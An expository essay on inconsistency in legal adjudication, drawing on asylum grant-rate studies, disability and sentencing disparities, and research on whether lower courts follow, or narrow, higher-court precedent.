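Fischman (2014) worked out these limits in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*. The rates of 62 and 29 percent are those of Justices Ginsburg and Thomas in the 2000 to 2009 terms, with liberal votes counted in place of grants. Because the two justices voted in the same cases, we know that they disagreed 41 percent of the time. That is fairly close to the minimum of 33 percent, as one would expect if the justices roughly agree on which cases are stronger and differ mainly in where they draw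 the line. In a trial court the true figure could be much higher. Fischman points out that if the parties settle the clearest disputes, the judges may not rank the remaining ones in the same order.

Two judges who each grant half of all claims may agree on every claim or on none. An agency that pushed its judges towards a common grant rate could therefore make its statistics look more consistent without treating similar applicants more alike.

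### Inconsistency, indeterminacy and error

Fischman defines three measures. Inconsistency is the chance that two randomly chosen judges would decide a randomly chosen case differently. Indeterminacy is the share of hard cases, meaning those in which the law doesn't require a particular result. Error is the share of cases in which the judge's decision conflicts with the result the law requires.

A researcher can calculate bounds on inconsistency without any theory of what the law requires, but less inconsistency does not necessarily mean that judges follow the law more closely. Fischman imagines two judges who decide every case wrongly in the same way. If a third judge joins them and decides every case correctly, inconsistency rises from zero to two-thirds, because the third judge disagrees with both colleagues, while the error rate falls from 100 percent to 67 percent.

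In a working-paper version of his article, Fischman calculates the trade-off between indeterminacy and error for 2,593 asylum claims that Chinese applicants brought in the New York Immigration Court in 2003. The judges' grant rates ranged fairly evenly from 2 to 89 percent, and two randomly chosen judges would have disagreed in between 29 and 52 percent of the cases. If every claim had one right answer, the judges got at least 20 percent of them wrong. If the law left a fifth of the claims open, they still got at least 10 percent wrong. The judges could have made no errors only if the law left at least 84 percent of the claims open, which is roughly the gap between the grant rates of the strictest and most lenient judges. Errors here include mistakes of fact, because an asylum ruling often depends on whether the judge believes the applicant.

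Fischman counted abandoned and withdrawn claims as denials, although many studies leave them out. Applicants were more likely to give up when they were assigned a judge who seldom granted asylum, so leaving those claims out understates the judge's effect. Some applicants or their lawyers evidently predicted the outcome once they knew who the judge was.

### Asylum before 2025

An asylum applicant has to show a well-founded fear of persecution because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership in a particular social group. Immigration judges, who are employees of the Department of Justice, decide most contested claims. They can't set precedent. The decisions of the Board of Immigration Appeals bind all of them unless the attorney general or a federal court changes the rule (Raman, Vera and Manna 2022, *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases*). So the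 judges in one courthouse work under the same statute and precedents.

In *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) analysed about 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges from 2000 to 2004. To make the comparisons fair, they focused on fifteen countries whose nationals often win asylum, removed most detained applicants, and excluded judges with few cases. They then compared judges only with colleagues in the same court, and finally only on applicants from a single country.

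| Court and applicants | Strictest judge grants | Most lenient judge grants | Court average | Cases these two would decide differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami, Colombians | 5% | 88% | 30% | 83–93% |
| New York, Albanians | 5% | 96% | 67% | 91–99% |
| San Francisco, Indians | 3% | 84% | 52% | 81–87% |
| Los Angeles, Chinese | 9% | 81% | 36% | 72–90% |

The last column applies Fischman's limits to their figures. The table compares the judges with the highest and lowest grant rates in each court, so it exaggerates the disparity a typical applicant faced. Even so, Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that about a third of the judges in Los Angeles, Miami and New York had grant rates more than 50 percent above or below their own court's average.

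That definition of an outlier depends heavily on the average grant rate. Among the New York judges hearing Albanian claims, the average was 67 percent, so even a judge who granted every claim would not have counted as an outlier. In Miami, where the average for all fifteen countries was 23 percent, a judge who granted 38 percent did count. The definition therefore makes generous offices look more uniform than strict ones. The asylum officers who decide many claims before a judge sees them had no outliers in one region's Ethiopian cases, but the average there was 72 percent.

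Differences between courts are harder to interpret. Chinese applicants won 7 percent of their cases in Atlanta and 76 percent in Orlando, but the government assigns applicants to courts by where they live, so the two groups may have had different claims. Random assignment of cases also doesn't explain why judges in the same court differ. Female judges granted asylum in 54 percent of cases and male judges in 37 percent, and judges who had worked for the immigration enforcement agency granted it less often the longer they had worked there. Judges' gender and work history aren't randomly assigned, so these patterns can only suggest causes.

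In 2006 the attorney general ordered a review of the disparities, and the courts responded with training, mentoring and closer supervision. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* reports that the gap between the strictest and most lenient judges narrowed in the following years, then widened by an average of 27 percent in sixteen courts between 2011 and 2016. By then the typical applicant faced a gap of 56 percentage points. Part of that increase may be an artefact, because TRAC compared a three-year window with a six-year one. A longer window lets more judges qualify for the count, and a larger group usually includes more extreme judges.

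### Asylum in 2025 and 2026

San Francisco had the widest gap between judges in TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), with one granting 4.8 percent of claims and another 97.1 percent. Those figures pool six years in which the national grant rate fell steeply. A judge who heard most of his cases in 2021 will look more lenient than one who started in 2024, even if both would have decided the same cases identically. Pooling can't account for most of a 92-point gap, but it makes the newer ranges a less reliable measure of differences between judges than those in *Refugee Roulette*.

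The national rate has since fallen from 38.2 percent in August 2024 to 19.2 percent a year later and 5.5 percent in June 2026, according to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026). The immigration courts' own figures, reported in The New American's *Trump Admin Ends “Era of Amnesty” in Immigration Courts*, show a similar fall, from 45.7 percent in fiscal 2024 to 8.8 percent in the first half of fiscal 2026.

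According to TRAC, 279 immigration judges were fired or resigned during fiscal 2025 and 2026, about 38 percent of those employed at the end of 2024. The administration removed judges with high grant rates, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Trump reshaped immigration court to crush asylum*. Bloomberg Law reported that officials told new recruits to grant asylum only in rare circumstances, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOJ pushes immigration judges to deny asylum in new training* (2026). Of the 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal 2021 to 2026, three-quarters denied a larger share at the end than at the beginning, and the increase averaged 33 percentage points. More than two dozen judges told The New York Times (2026) that they felt pressure to order deportations or lose their jobs.

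The cases may have changed too. *Rumors of Asylum's Death Have Been Greatly Somewhat Slightly Exaggerated* (2026), a post on The Asylumist, a blog for asylum seekers that is hostile to the administration's policy, says that many people who crossed the border under President Biden had extremely weak claims and are only now getting their hearings. TRAC also found that the decline began under Biden and continued under the next president without a visible break. Random assignment can't rule out a change in the cases, because it makes judges comparable only within the same period. New precedents probably also account for some of the decline. In July 2025, for example, the Board ruled in Matter of K-E-S-G- that a social group defined only by sex and nationality is too broad to qualify for asylum.

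Whatever the causes, asylum rulings have become much easier to forecast. Someone who always guessed "denied" in June 2026 would have been right about 94 percent of the time. Judges also have less room to disagree, since two judges who each grant 5.5 percent of claims can differ in at most 11 percent of cases. But if the law required asylum in 30 percent of those cases, judges who granted 5.5 percent would have been wrong at least 24 percent of the time, however well they agreed. If only about 5.5 percent of the claims qualified for asylum, the judges may have made few mistakes.

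### Disability benefits

When the Social Security Administration denies people disability benefits, they can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge. Robert Dixon examined 252 of these judges, then called hearing examiners, in a 1972 article that Ramji-Nogales and colleagues cite. Most of them, 153, overturned between 36 and 55 percent of the denials they heard, but 19 overturned 66 to 80 percent and 26 overturned 21 to 30 percent.

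In 1978 the agency adopted a grid that uses a claimant's age, education, work experience and remaining physical capacity to determine whether she is disabled. Fischman notes that the agency justified the grid partly as a way to reduce inconsistency. Few legal rules are more determinate, but the judge still has to decide how much the claimant can lift, how long she can stand, and whether to believe her account of her pain. These findings determine which cell of the grid applies.

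The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated in 2017 that a typical claimant's chance of success could still vary by as much as 46 percentage points depending on the judge. The spread had shrunk by about five points since 2007. Agency officials credited better training and more quality reviews rather than new law.

The federal district courts that review these decisions also disagree. Jonah Gelbach and David Marcus reported in a 2016 study for the Administrative Conference of the United States that some districts sent about 20 percent of cases back to the agency and others about 70 percent. Neither claimants nor the administrative judges under review are randomly assigned to districts, so the gap doesn't reflect differences among the reviewing judges alone. Part of it followed circuit boundaries, as one would expect if each court of appeals'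 precedents influenced the districts below it. Shared precedent may therefore make judges' decisions more alike within a circuit while preserving differences between circuits.

### Sentencing with binding rules and without them

Federal sentencing is a better test of binding rules, because the same courts have worked without them, under them, and then under a weaker version. Before November 1987, federal judges could choose almost any sentence up to the statutory maximum. The sentencing guidelines then gave them a table of offence levels and criminal histories, with a range of months in each cell, and required them to stay within the range except in unusual cases. In United States v. Booker (2005), the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory, so judges still had to calculate the range but no longer had to follow it.

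James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith compared judges who had similar caseloads. In 1986 and 1987, the average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17 percent, or 4.9 months. In the first years of the federal sentencing guidelines, from 1988 to 1993, the difference was about 11 percent, or 3.9 months. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues point out that Congress thought the original disparity bad enough to justify a statute, although it was tiny compared with the disparity they found in asylum cases.

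The guidelines seem to have mattered, but a drop of one month is modest for a rule that bound every federal judge. The percentage drop is larger partly because sentences grew longer. The comparison also covers only averages, and two judges with the same average sentence could still rank the same defendants quite differently, just as two judges with the same grant rate can disagree about which asylum claims to grant.

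Crystal Yang linked almost 400,000 defendants to the judges who sentenced them and found that disparities between judges doubled after Booker. Before the decision, a defendant whose judge was one standard deviation harsher than average could expect about three extra months in prison. After later rulings confirmed judges' freedom to depart from the guidelines, the difference was about six months. In 2019 the Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines, compared judges within 30 cities and found that in most of them, a defendant's sentence had come to depend more on which judge took the case.

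Disparity fell when the guidelines became binding and rose when they stopped being binding, so a general trend can't easily explain both changes. Judges who joined the bench after Booker followed the guidelines less closely than those who had worked under the mandatory version, so habit probably matters too. But Yang also found that prosecutors applied mandatory minimum sentences selectively, depending on the judge. Some of the difference between judges' sentences therefore reflects prosecutors' choices, which a rule that binds only judges would not constrain.

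### Whether unequal results are worth tolerating

In *Learning to Live with Unequal Justice*, a response to *Refugee Roulette*, Legomsky asks whether an asylum system can achieve substantial consistency without unacceptable sacrifices. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* (2008), he concluded that we must sometimes "learn to live with unequal justice because the alternatives are worse." He feared that politicians would respond to the disparities by firing the judges they regarded as outliers, which would weaken judges' already limited independence.

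Ramji-Nogales and colleagues reject quotas because nobody knows the correct grant rate, and the average rate isn't necessarily correct. They recommend stricter hiring, more training and stronger appellate review instead. Legomsky thinks such reforms would bring only marginal improvements, partly because he believes the law leaves many asylum claims open. Fischman explains that better training and careful appellate review should lead to the right answer more often if most claims have one, but that otherwise review mainly replaces one person's discretion with another's.

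Legomsky's fear was well founded. The attorney general had already removed Board members whom the previous administration had appointed, and the share of asylum appeals the Board decided for the applicant fell from 37 percent in fiscal 2001 to 13 percent a year later. The departures of 2025 and 2026 were far more numerous. They probably made judges more consistent, but for reasons that have little to do with applying the law accurately.

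Still, independence is a weaker defence of the most extreme judges. David Daugherty, a Social Security judge in West Virginia, awarded benefits in all but four of the 1,284 cases he decided in fiscal 2010. He later pleaded guilty to taking payments from a lawyer whose clients he approved. His approval rate could not prove corruption, but it was a very good reason to look at his files. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues sensibly treat an unusual rate as grounds for investigation but not for discipline.

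### What shared precedent settles in mass adjudication

Precedent is better at settling which kinds of claim qualify than whether a particular applicant is telling the truth. Congress declared in 1996 that forced abortion and forced sterilization count as persecution, and the Board ruled the following year, in Matter of C-Y-Z-, that a man could qualify because the authorities had sterilized his wife. The main question left in such cases was whether to believe the applicant. In New York, where judges all had to apply this generous rule, individual judges' grant rates for Chinese claims ranged from 2 to 89 percent.

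The rule could still have had a large influence, since many husbands would have lost without it. Precedent can change thousands of outcomes without reducing the differences between judges. Keith, Holmes and Miller (2013), in *Explaining the Divergence in Asylum Grant Rates among Immigration Judges*, quote David Law's remark that precedent provides "only limited guidance" because asylum claims depend so much on their own facts. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues decline to recommend a more detailed code because they know of no evidence that disagreement about the law causes the disparities, which could just as easily come from differences in how sceptical judges are.

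Raman and colleagues conclude that asylum outcomes depend mostly on the judge and the political climate, not on the merits. Their data cover nearly six million proceedings but have no information on the merits of any claim, so the conclusion is too strong. The disparities could also arise if all judges respond to strong evidence but need different amounts of it to grant asylum.

Some of the disagreement concerns facts that many cases share. In one regional asylum office, officers were fairly consistent overall, but their grant rates for Indian applicants ranged from 3 to 88 percent. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues suspect that the officers disagreed about how much persecution there was in India or how common fraud was among Indian applicants. Precedent can address conditions in a country. British immigration tribunals designate certain decisions as country guidance, and later judges must follow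 their findings about those conditions unless strong evidence justifies a departure. Such a decision could establish whether members of a persecuted group can live safely in another part of their country, but each judge would still have to decide whether the applicant belongs to the group.

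## Measuring whether lower courts follow higher courts

The wide gaps between asylum judges don't show that any of them disobey precedent. To find out, a researcher first has to define compliance. It means deciding cases as the higher court's rulings require, but scholars have used the word in a loose and a strict sense. In the loose sense, a lower court complies as long as it does not openly refuse to apply a ruling. In the strict sense, it complies only if it decides each case the way the higher court would have.

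By the loose measure, lower courts appear to comply almost always. *The Hierarchy of Justice* (Songer, Segal and Cameron, 1994) reports that earlier studies of the lower federal courts found few examples of noncompliance. The strict measure is harder to meet, because a court can cite every relevant ruling respectfully and still reach results that the higher court would reject. It is also harder to apply, because the higher court never decides most of the cases.

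### Police searches before two courts

Songer and colleagues therefore estimated how the Supreme Court would have decided typical appeals. They recorded the facts of about 1,000 police searches that the appeals courts reviewed between 1961 and 1990, and of all 195 that the Supreme Court reviewed. These facts included where the police searched, whether they had a warrant and whether they had made an arrest. The researchers then ran a separate regression for each level of court to see how much each fact mattered to its decisions.

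Most facts affected decisions in the same direction in both courts. Judges were less likely to uphold a search of a home or business, and more likely to uphold a search made with a warrant. The regressions also estimate how each court would treat the same search. The last column of the table applies Fischman's lower limit, the gap between two rates, to these estimates.

| Type of search | Supreme Court upholds | Appeals courts uphold | Fewest cases decided differently |
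|---|---|---|---|
| Full search of a business in 1969, no warrant or probable cause | 13% | 22% | 9% |
| Limited search of a home in 1976 after an unlawful arrest, no warrant or probable cause | 52% | 35% | 17% |
| Limited search of a business in 1976, with a warrant | 83% | 54% | 29% |
| Urgent search in 1983 during a valid arrest, in a place with little privacy | 99.8% | 94.5% | 5% |

Both courts rank the four searches in the same order and agree most closely at the extremes. In the third row, though, an appeals court that never defied the Supreme Court would still have decided at least 29 cases in 100 differently. The Supreme Court estimates come from only 195 searches, which the justices mostly chose to review, so some of these gaps may be statistical noise.

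Songer and colleagues call this kind of agreement congruence and distinguish it from responsiveness, which means changing direction when the higher court does, even if the lower court doesn't always agree with it. The Supreme Court became steadily more likely to uphold police searches after 1968. Songer and colleagues estimate that a search with a 50 percent chance of being upheld there in 1968 would have had an 89 percent chance in 1990. In the appeals courts, the chance rose from 50 to 73 percent, about half as large a shift on the regression's log-odds scale.

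The judges' politics also mattered. A search with a 50 percent chance of being upheld by the most liberal panel in the sample had an 87 percent chance with the most conservative one. The measure of politics is slightly circular, because Songer and colleagues weighted traits such as region and religion by how well they predicted these same votes, but an unweighted index gave nearly the same results.

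The measure of the Supreme Court's shift is only a count of years since Warren Burger became chief justice, so it could reflect anything else that was gradually changing. Adding panel ideology and public opinion to the regression left the estimate almost unchanged, so new appointments and the public mood are less likely explanations. But a steady trend still can't link a change in the appeals courts to any particular precedent.

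### The Court that set the precedent and the Court now sitting

Strict compliance is ambiguous when the Supreme Court's membership has changed since it set a precedent. A lower court might follow the precedent as the justices who wrote it would have wanted, or as the current justices would prefer. Westerland, Segal and colleagues tried to separate the two in *Strategic Defiance and Compliance in the U.S. Courts of Appeals* (2010).

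"Strategic Defiance and Compliance in the U.S. Courts of Appeals" takes a random sample of 500 Supreme Court decisions from the 1953 to 1990 terms and traces how appeals courts treated them up to 2000. It relies on Shepard's Citations, a reference service that labels later opinions as following, distinguishing or criticizing an earlier one. Of the 10,198 treatments, about 50 percent complied with the precedent, 21 percent were neutral and 29 percent deviated from it.

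The 29 percent figure greatly overstates disobedience, because most of the deviations were cases in which the court "distinguished" the precedent, meaning it found the facts different enough for the precedent not to apply. A judge who correctly says that a ruling about cars does not govern houses is complying with it. But judges can also evade a precedent by reading it narrowly, and the label "distinguished" covers both. *The Vanishing Common Law Judge?* (2017) regards some resistance of this kind by trial judges as a normal part of how the common law develops.

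Comparisons between precedents are more informative than the totals. Westerland and colleagues placed the justices and appeals judges on a common ideological scale. When the current Supreme Court was ideologically close to the one that had set the precedent, appeals courts followed the precedent 54 percent of the time and deviated from it 25 percent. When the two Courts were far apart, appeals courts followed it 41 percent of the time and deviated 37 percent. The appeals panel's ideological distance from either Court made no measurable difference.

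Westerland and colleagues infer that appeals courts are faithful agents of the current justices. But a panel that treats an old liberal precedent harshly may instead be following a newer conservative one that limits it. The study controlled for the number of times the Supreme Court had treated the precedent negatively, though that number doesn't measure how much of the precedent remained in force.

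Working out what the current justices want is also harder for a panel than the theory implies. In 1999 the Fourth Circuit held that a federal statute, not Miranda, governed the use of confessions. On the ideological scale, the panel and the Supreme Court of 1999 were both well to the right of the Court that decided Miranda, so Westerland and colleagues read the ruling as conformity to the current Court. A year later the justices reversed it by seven votes to two. The Court also rejected the Fifth Circuit's 1996 refusal to follow Bakke on university admissions when it reaffirmed the value of student diversity in 2003. The Missouri Supreme Court correctly anticipated the justices when it refused to follow a decision allowing the execution of offenders who were under 18 at the time of their crimes, and they upheld its ruling in 2005 by five votes to four.

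A circuit's earlier treatment of a precedent mattered more than Westerland and colleagues expected. A panel followed the precedent 43 percent of the time when its circuit had not treated it positively before, 64 percent after ten positive treatments, and more than 91 percent after thirty. Some precedents apply to more cases than others, which would produce part of this pattern. But circuits do develop their own readings of the same law. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* reports that nearly 100 conflicts between circuits emerged or widened in 2025 without being resolved. A litigant therefore needs to know both a Supreme Court precedent and how the local circuit has read it.

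### New precedents and pending district cases

In all these comparisons, something other than the precedent could have influenced both courts. Daniel Chen, Jens Frankenreiter and Susan Yeh found a way around this in *Judicial compliance in district courts*, a 2016 working paper that became Chen (2023). They use the fact that judges are assigned to appeals largely at random. The judges' views affect the ruling, which binds every district court in the circuit, so precedents differ between regions partly by chance.

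One study covered only district court cases filed before the appeals court ruled and decided afterwards, so the new precedent could not have prompted the lawsuits. District courts were 29 to 37 percentage points more likely to rule the way the appeals court had.

A hypothetical example shows how chance assignment can produce such an estimate. Suppose some circuits happen to draw panels that rule for the plaintiff 70 percent of the time, while others draw panels that do so 50 percent of the time. District judges then rule for the plaintiff in 46 percent of pending cases in the first group and 40 percent in the second. Precedents favouring plaintiffs were 20 points more common in the first group, and plaintiffs won 6 points more often, so each such precedent raised a plaintiff's chance of winning by about 6/20, or 30 percentage points.

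This estimate measures influence, not strict compliance. Many pending cases would have ended the same way under either precedent, and others in the same area of law would have turned on a different point. So the effect could be 30 points even if every lower court followed precedent, and it would still matter greatly to the litigants whose cases it changed.

The effect appeared when the earlier case was in the same area of law and the appeals court had decided it on the merits rather than on procedural grounds. This suggests that district judges responded to the legal content of the ruling. If they had only been adjusting to their circuit's political mood, rulings in other areas of law might have affected their decisions too.

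The design assumes that panels are assigned at random, which Chilton and Levy (2015) dispute in *Challenging the Randomness of Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals*. A departure from randomness would matter here only if it were related to the cases pending in the district courts, which seems unlikely if it comes from judges' schedules. Settlement is a bigger worry. After a precedent that favours plaintiffs, defendants may settle the cases they now expect to lose, leaving weaker ones for judges to decide. That would make the precedent's effect look smaller than it was, though other patterns of settlement could exaggerate it.

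The laboratory experiments found that precedents had little effect on judges, but those precedents came from the same court the judges imagined sitting on. Chen studied precedents from a court that can reverse the judge, in areas of law the judge knows well. We would expect this contrast if vertical precedent is much stronger than horizontal precedent.

### One precedent, binding in some courts and not in others

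A published ruling by an appeals panel binds later panels in its own circuit, and normally only the full court can overrule it. In other circuits the ruling is only persuasive, so judges may ignore it. Hinkle (2013), in *The Role of the U.S. Courts of Appeals in Legal Development*, used this difference to compare how judges treat the same precedent when it binds them and when it does not.

She collected 15,517 published appeals opinions citing the Fourth Amendment, which covers police searches, and paired each panel opinion from 2000 to 2010 with every earlier opinion it could have cited. Of the more than 60 million pairs, 33,263 were actual citations. Judges were about 80 percent more likely to criticize, distinguish or otherwise treat a cited precedent negatively if it came from another circuit. The absolute difference was only about two percentage points, because negative treatment is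 uncommon in any circuit.

Hinkle argues that stare decisis is the only logical explanation for the lower rate of negative treatment of binding precedents. It is a good explanation, but judges may also dislike criticizing colleagues they work with. Judges were similarly less likely to treat their own past opinions negatively. Ideological distance from a precedent increased the likelihood of negative treatment by about the same amount whether or not the precedent was binding. The duty to follow precedent therefore seems to have lowered the rate of negative treatment without reducing the influence of judges' politics.

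Her evidence on which cases judges cite is less stable. In the dissertation, ideology affected the choice of non-binding precedents about four times as much as the choice of binding ones. The published article, *Legal constraint in the US courts of appeals* (2015), covers opinions from 1990 to 2010 and matches binding precedents with comparable non-binding ones. In its results, that difference disappeared, but the restraint on negative treatment remained. Leaving out an inconvenient case is much harder to notice than criticizing it, so the article's results fit the idea that judges follow precedent most carefully where others can see.

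### Why lower courts comply

A judge who wants to avoid reversal has a reason to follow the higher court, but the Supreme Court very rarely reverses appeals courts. It did so in under 2 percent of the search cases that Songer and colleagues studied. They argue that the threat can still work because losing litigants act as fire alarms. A panel that ignores precedent knows that the losing litigant will ask the Supreme Court to step in.

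To test this, they compared cases in which the loser sought review with cases in which nobody did. As the theory predicts, the panel's politics seemed to matter more in the first group and the Supreme Court's trend more in the second. But neither estimate of the effect of the panel's politics was distinguishable from zero, so the difference between those estimates could easily be chance, although they call the support for the theory strong.

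David Klein and Robert Hume tested the fear of reversal more directly in 2003. If that fear makes judges comply, they should comply more in cases the Supreme Court is more likely to review. Hinkle reports that Klein and Hume found less compliance when reversal was more likely. This may be partly because the Supreme Court tends to review cases in which the law is unclear. Chen's finding that reversals had no significant effect on later district rulings is also evidence against a simple fear of reversal, although it doesn't rule out a modest effect.

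Judges may follow higher courts because they think they should. Strayhorn (2013), in *Institutions and Legal Consistency in the U.S. Courts of Appeals*, describes a long disagreement between scholars who believe judges have absorbed a duty to obey the law and those who think institutions constrain them. The historian Robert Cover gives an example of the first view in his study of antislavery judges who enforced the Fugitive Slave Act. They had a strong moral reason to refuse but were committed to the rule of law. Duty can also explain why appeals judges follow precedent even though they have life tenure and little chance of promotion.

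Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller's whistleblower theory, published in 1998, holds that judges follow doctrine more closely when a colleague might expose them for departing from it. They studied D.C. Circuit cases in which judges had to apply the Chevron rule on deferring to federal agencies, and found that panels followed the doctrine more faithfully when they included a judge from the other political party. The threat of exposure could explain that result, but the colleague could also have persuaded the others or noticed something they had overlooked.

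District judges decide alone, so Chen's results show that precedent can have a large effect without a whistleblower on the bench. The losing side can generally still appeal and point out a departure from precedent, however. A sense of duty that is stronger when others are watching seems to fit the evidence best. It explains why judges comply even though reversals are rare, and why appeals judges are careful about what they openly say about a binding precedent.

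### Interim orders in 2025

Judges can follow a higher court only if they can tell what it requires. *The (Dis)Advantage of Certainty* (2024) found that appeals courts treat Supreme Court precedents more favourably when the opinions use more certain language. *The hierarchical influence of courts of appeals on district courts* (2015) found that after an appeals court intervenes in a case, the content and context of its opinion greatly affect whether the district court changes the outcome.

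The Supreme Court's interim orders, which decide whether a ruling takes effect while the case continues, often give lower courts little guidance. The Court usually issues them without oral argument and sometimes without reasons. In spring 2025 the Trump administration had several requests for such orders pending, and Vladeck, in *Setting the Record Straight on the Anti-Trump Injunctions*, thought one about Department of Education grants might be ready first. In April, in Department of Education v. California, five justices let the administration stop paying those grants. They wrote in a short opinion that a suit to make the government pay money it owed under a contract probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, not in a district court.

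In June, William Young, a district judge in Boston, ruled that the National Institutes of Health had unlawfully cancelled research grants. The First Circuit refused to suspend his ruling because it thought the case differed from Department of Education v. California. In August the Supreme Court suspended the part that restored the grants. Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justice Kavanaugh, wrote that judges may disagree with the Court's decisions but are "never free to defy them". He said this was the third time in weeks that the Court had had to intervene in a case that its precedents squarely controlled. Young apologised in court and said he had not realised that the Court's emergency orders were precedent.

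Gorsuch had a point about the grants. The reason the Court gave in April applied to research grants about as well as to teacher training, and in July the Court had said in Trump v. Boyle that interim orders should inform how judges handle similar cases. If lower courts treat every grant programme as a new question, the justices have to decide the same issue repeatedly.

Other judges objected to the word "defy". In September, Allison Burroughs, another Boston district judge, ruled for Harvard University in a dispute over its funding. She wrote that district courts were trying to find the right answer as the law changed quickly, and that they had to reconcile older precedents with interim orders that seemed to set those precedents aside without much explanation. Justice Kagan had made a related complaint in Boyle, where the majority relied on an earlier interim order that contained little reasoning.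 The administration's many victories that year don't settle whether lower courts were defying the Supreme Court, because the administration chose which losses to take there.

Young and the First Circuit complied in the loose sense, since they distinguished the April order and did not reject it. Strict compliance would have been difficult. Four justices would have suspended Young's whole ruling and four would have left all of it in force. Justice Barrett cast the deciding vote on each half, suspending the restoration of the grants but not the part of the ruling that struck down the agency's internal guidance. To match the Supreme Court's decision exactly, a district judge would have had to choose a combination that eight of the nine justices rejected. The vote on the grants was easier to foresee, because the five justices in the April majority were still on the Court and all voted the same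 way again.

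## Detecting lower courts that narrow a precedent without defying it

If Justice Gorsuch was right that the Supreme Court's April 2025 order plainly covered the research grants, and the First Circuit's judges knew it, the judges neither followed the precedent nor openly refused to. In *Narrowing Precedent in the Supreme Court* (2014), the law professor Richard Re calls this narrowing, which he defines as deliberately reading a precedent to cover less than it does on its best reading.

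### Narrowing, distinguishing and overruling

Re classifies a court's use of precedent by whether the best reading covers the new case and whether the court applies it.

| | Best reading covers the case | Best reading does not cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Court applies the precedent | Follows | Extends |
| Court does not apply it | Narrows | Distinguishes |

In United States v. Robinson (1973), for example, the Supreme Court let police search anyone they lawfully arrest, whether or not they expect to find anything. The best reading seems to cover whatever is in the person's pockets. A judge follows the rule by applying it to a wallet in a pocket, extends it by applying it to a bag the suspect left at home, or distinguishes it by refusing to apply it to that bag. Before 2014, several courts probably narrowed the rule by refusing to apply it to smartphones in suspects' pockets.

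Overruling Robinson would have ended the rule for wallets too. Narrowing leaves a precedent in force for other cases, so a lower court can do it without claiming the power to overrule it.

Narrowing and distinguishing look the same in a written opinion, because in both the court says the precedent doesn't apply. The court is narrowing if that claim is wrong and, on Re's definition, if the court knows it is wrong. Judges hardly ever admit that a precedent covers a case they are excluding from it, so a researcher has to establish the best reading of the precedent and then guess whether the judges shared it.

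Judges occasionally make narrowing easier to detect by openly criticizing the precedent. In Boumediene v. Bush (2008), the Supreme Court held that foreign prisoners at Guantánamo Bay could challenge their detention in court. According to Re's 2016 SCOTUSblog post, *Legal scholarship highlight*, several D.C. Circuit judges openly criticized that decision while reading it narrowly.

### Gun control after Heller

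In District of Columbia v. Heller (2008), the Supreme Court struck down a handgun ban and held that the Second Amendment protects an individual right to keep a handgun at home for self-defense. Justice Stevens feared in dissent that many other gun laws would be struck down too. Very few were, which SCOTUSblog attributes to lower courts quickly limiting the decision's effect.

Highland Park, a suburb of Chicago, banned semi-automatic rifles such as the AR-15. Millions of Americans own these rifles, and the Supreme Court had said in Heller that the Second Amendment protects weapons in common use for lawful purposes. The Seventh Circuit still upheld the ban in 2015, by two votes to one. Judge Easterbrook's majority opinion discussed Heller at length, but he thought it circular to ask how many people own a weapon, since a weapon can become common only if legislatures haven't banned it. He asked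 instead whether such weapons were common when the states ratified the Amendment or had a connection to a militia, and whether residents could still defend themselves adequately. He reasoned that they could, because they were allowed to keep handguns and most long guns.

There is a good argument that the Highland Park ruling narrowed Heller. In Heller, the Court said that letting residents keep other firearms did not justify banning handguns. When the Court declined to review the Highland Park case, Justice Scalia, who wrote Heller, joined a dissent by Justice Thomas that called the ruling noncompliance. But in Heller the Court had relied on the special popularity of handguns to reject the argument about other firearms, and had suggested that legislatures could ban military rifles such as the M-16. A judge could honestly think that Heller left open whether they could also ban the AR-15.

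In a 2016 gun case, Judge Alice Batchelder wrote that her court and others had engaged in "narrowing from below", Re's term for lower courts narrowing a higher court's precedent. In 2022 the Supreme Court rejected the method that most appeals courts had built on Heller and told them to compare gun laws with historical ones. Appeals courts continued to uphold bans on such rifles, including Maryland's in 2024.

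The Supreme Court rarely corrects such readings one at a time. By July 2026, a challenge to assault weapons bans was on its way to the justices (Birle, 2026, *'Assault weapons' bans are on their way to the Supreme Court*). On the first day of the term that October, the Court refused to hear 48 other firearms cases and left nine pending (Duke Center for Firearms Law, 2026, *SCOTUS Gun Watch 10/5/2026*). Someone who had read only *Heller* in 2008 would probably have expected courts to strike down bans on popular rifles. The appeals courts' decisions were a much better guide to what happened over the following years.

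### Precedents the justices have turned against

Bradley and Grove (2025), in *Disfavored Supreme Court Precedent in the Lower Federal Courts*, studied how appeals courts treat precedents that the Supreme Court has signaled it dislikes but has not overruled. They examined the Lemon test for government support of religion, the Chevron rule on deferring to federal agencies, and Bivens v. Six Unknown Named Agents (1971), which lets people sue federal officials for damages for violating their constitutional rights. The Court allowed two more kinds of Bivens claim by 1980 and has rejected every new kind it has considered since.

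For each precedent, Bradley and Grove searched the legal database Westlaw for appeals court decisions and sampled them at regular intervals. They coded how the court treated the precedent and which party's president nominated each judge on the panel.

| Precedent | Decisions found | Sample coded | What appeals courts did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon, 1971–2023 | 366 | Every fifth, about 73 | Applied the test steadily until 2022 |
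| Bivens, 1971–2023 | 1,610 | Every tenth to 2014, then every fifth | Accepted a smaller share of claims from the mid-1990s; successful claims fell sharply after 2017 |
| Chevron, 2013–2023 | 288 | Every fifth, about 58 | Kept deferring until about 2021, then did so much less |

They found no substantial effect of party in any of the three areas.

The Lemon results contradict the Supreme Court's account of the test. When the Court ruled for a praying football coach in 2022, it faulted the Ninth Circuit for relying on a test that the justices had "long ago abandoned". But appeals judges appointed by presidents of both parties had been applying it for decades. The Tenth Circuit explained in 2009 that the Supreme Court might be free to ignore Lemon, but "this court is not".

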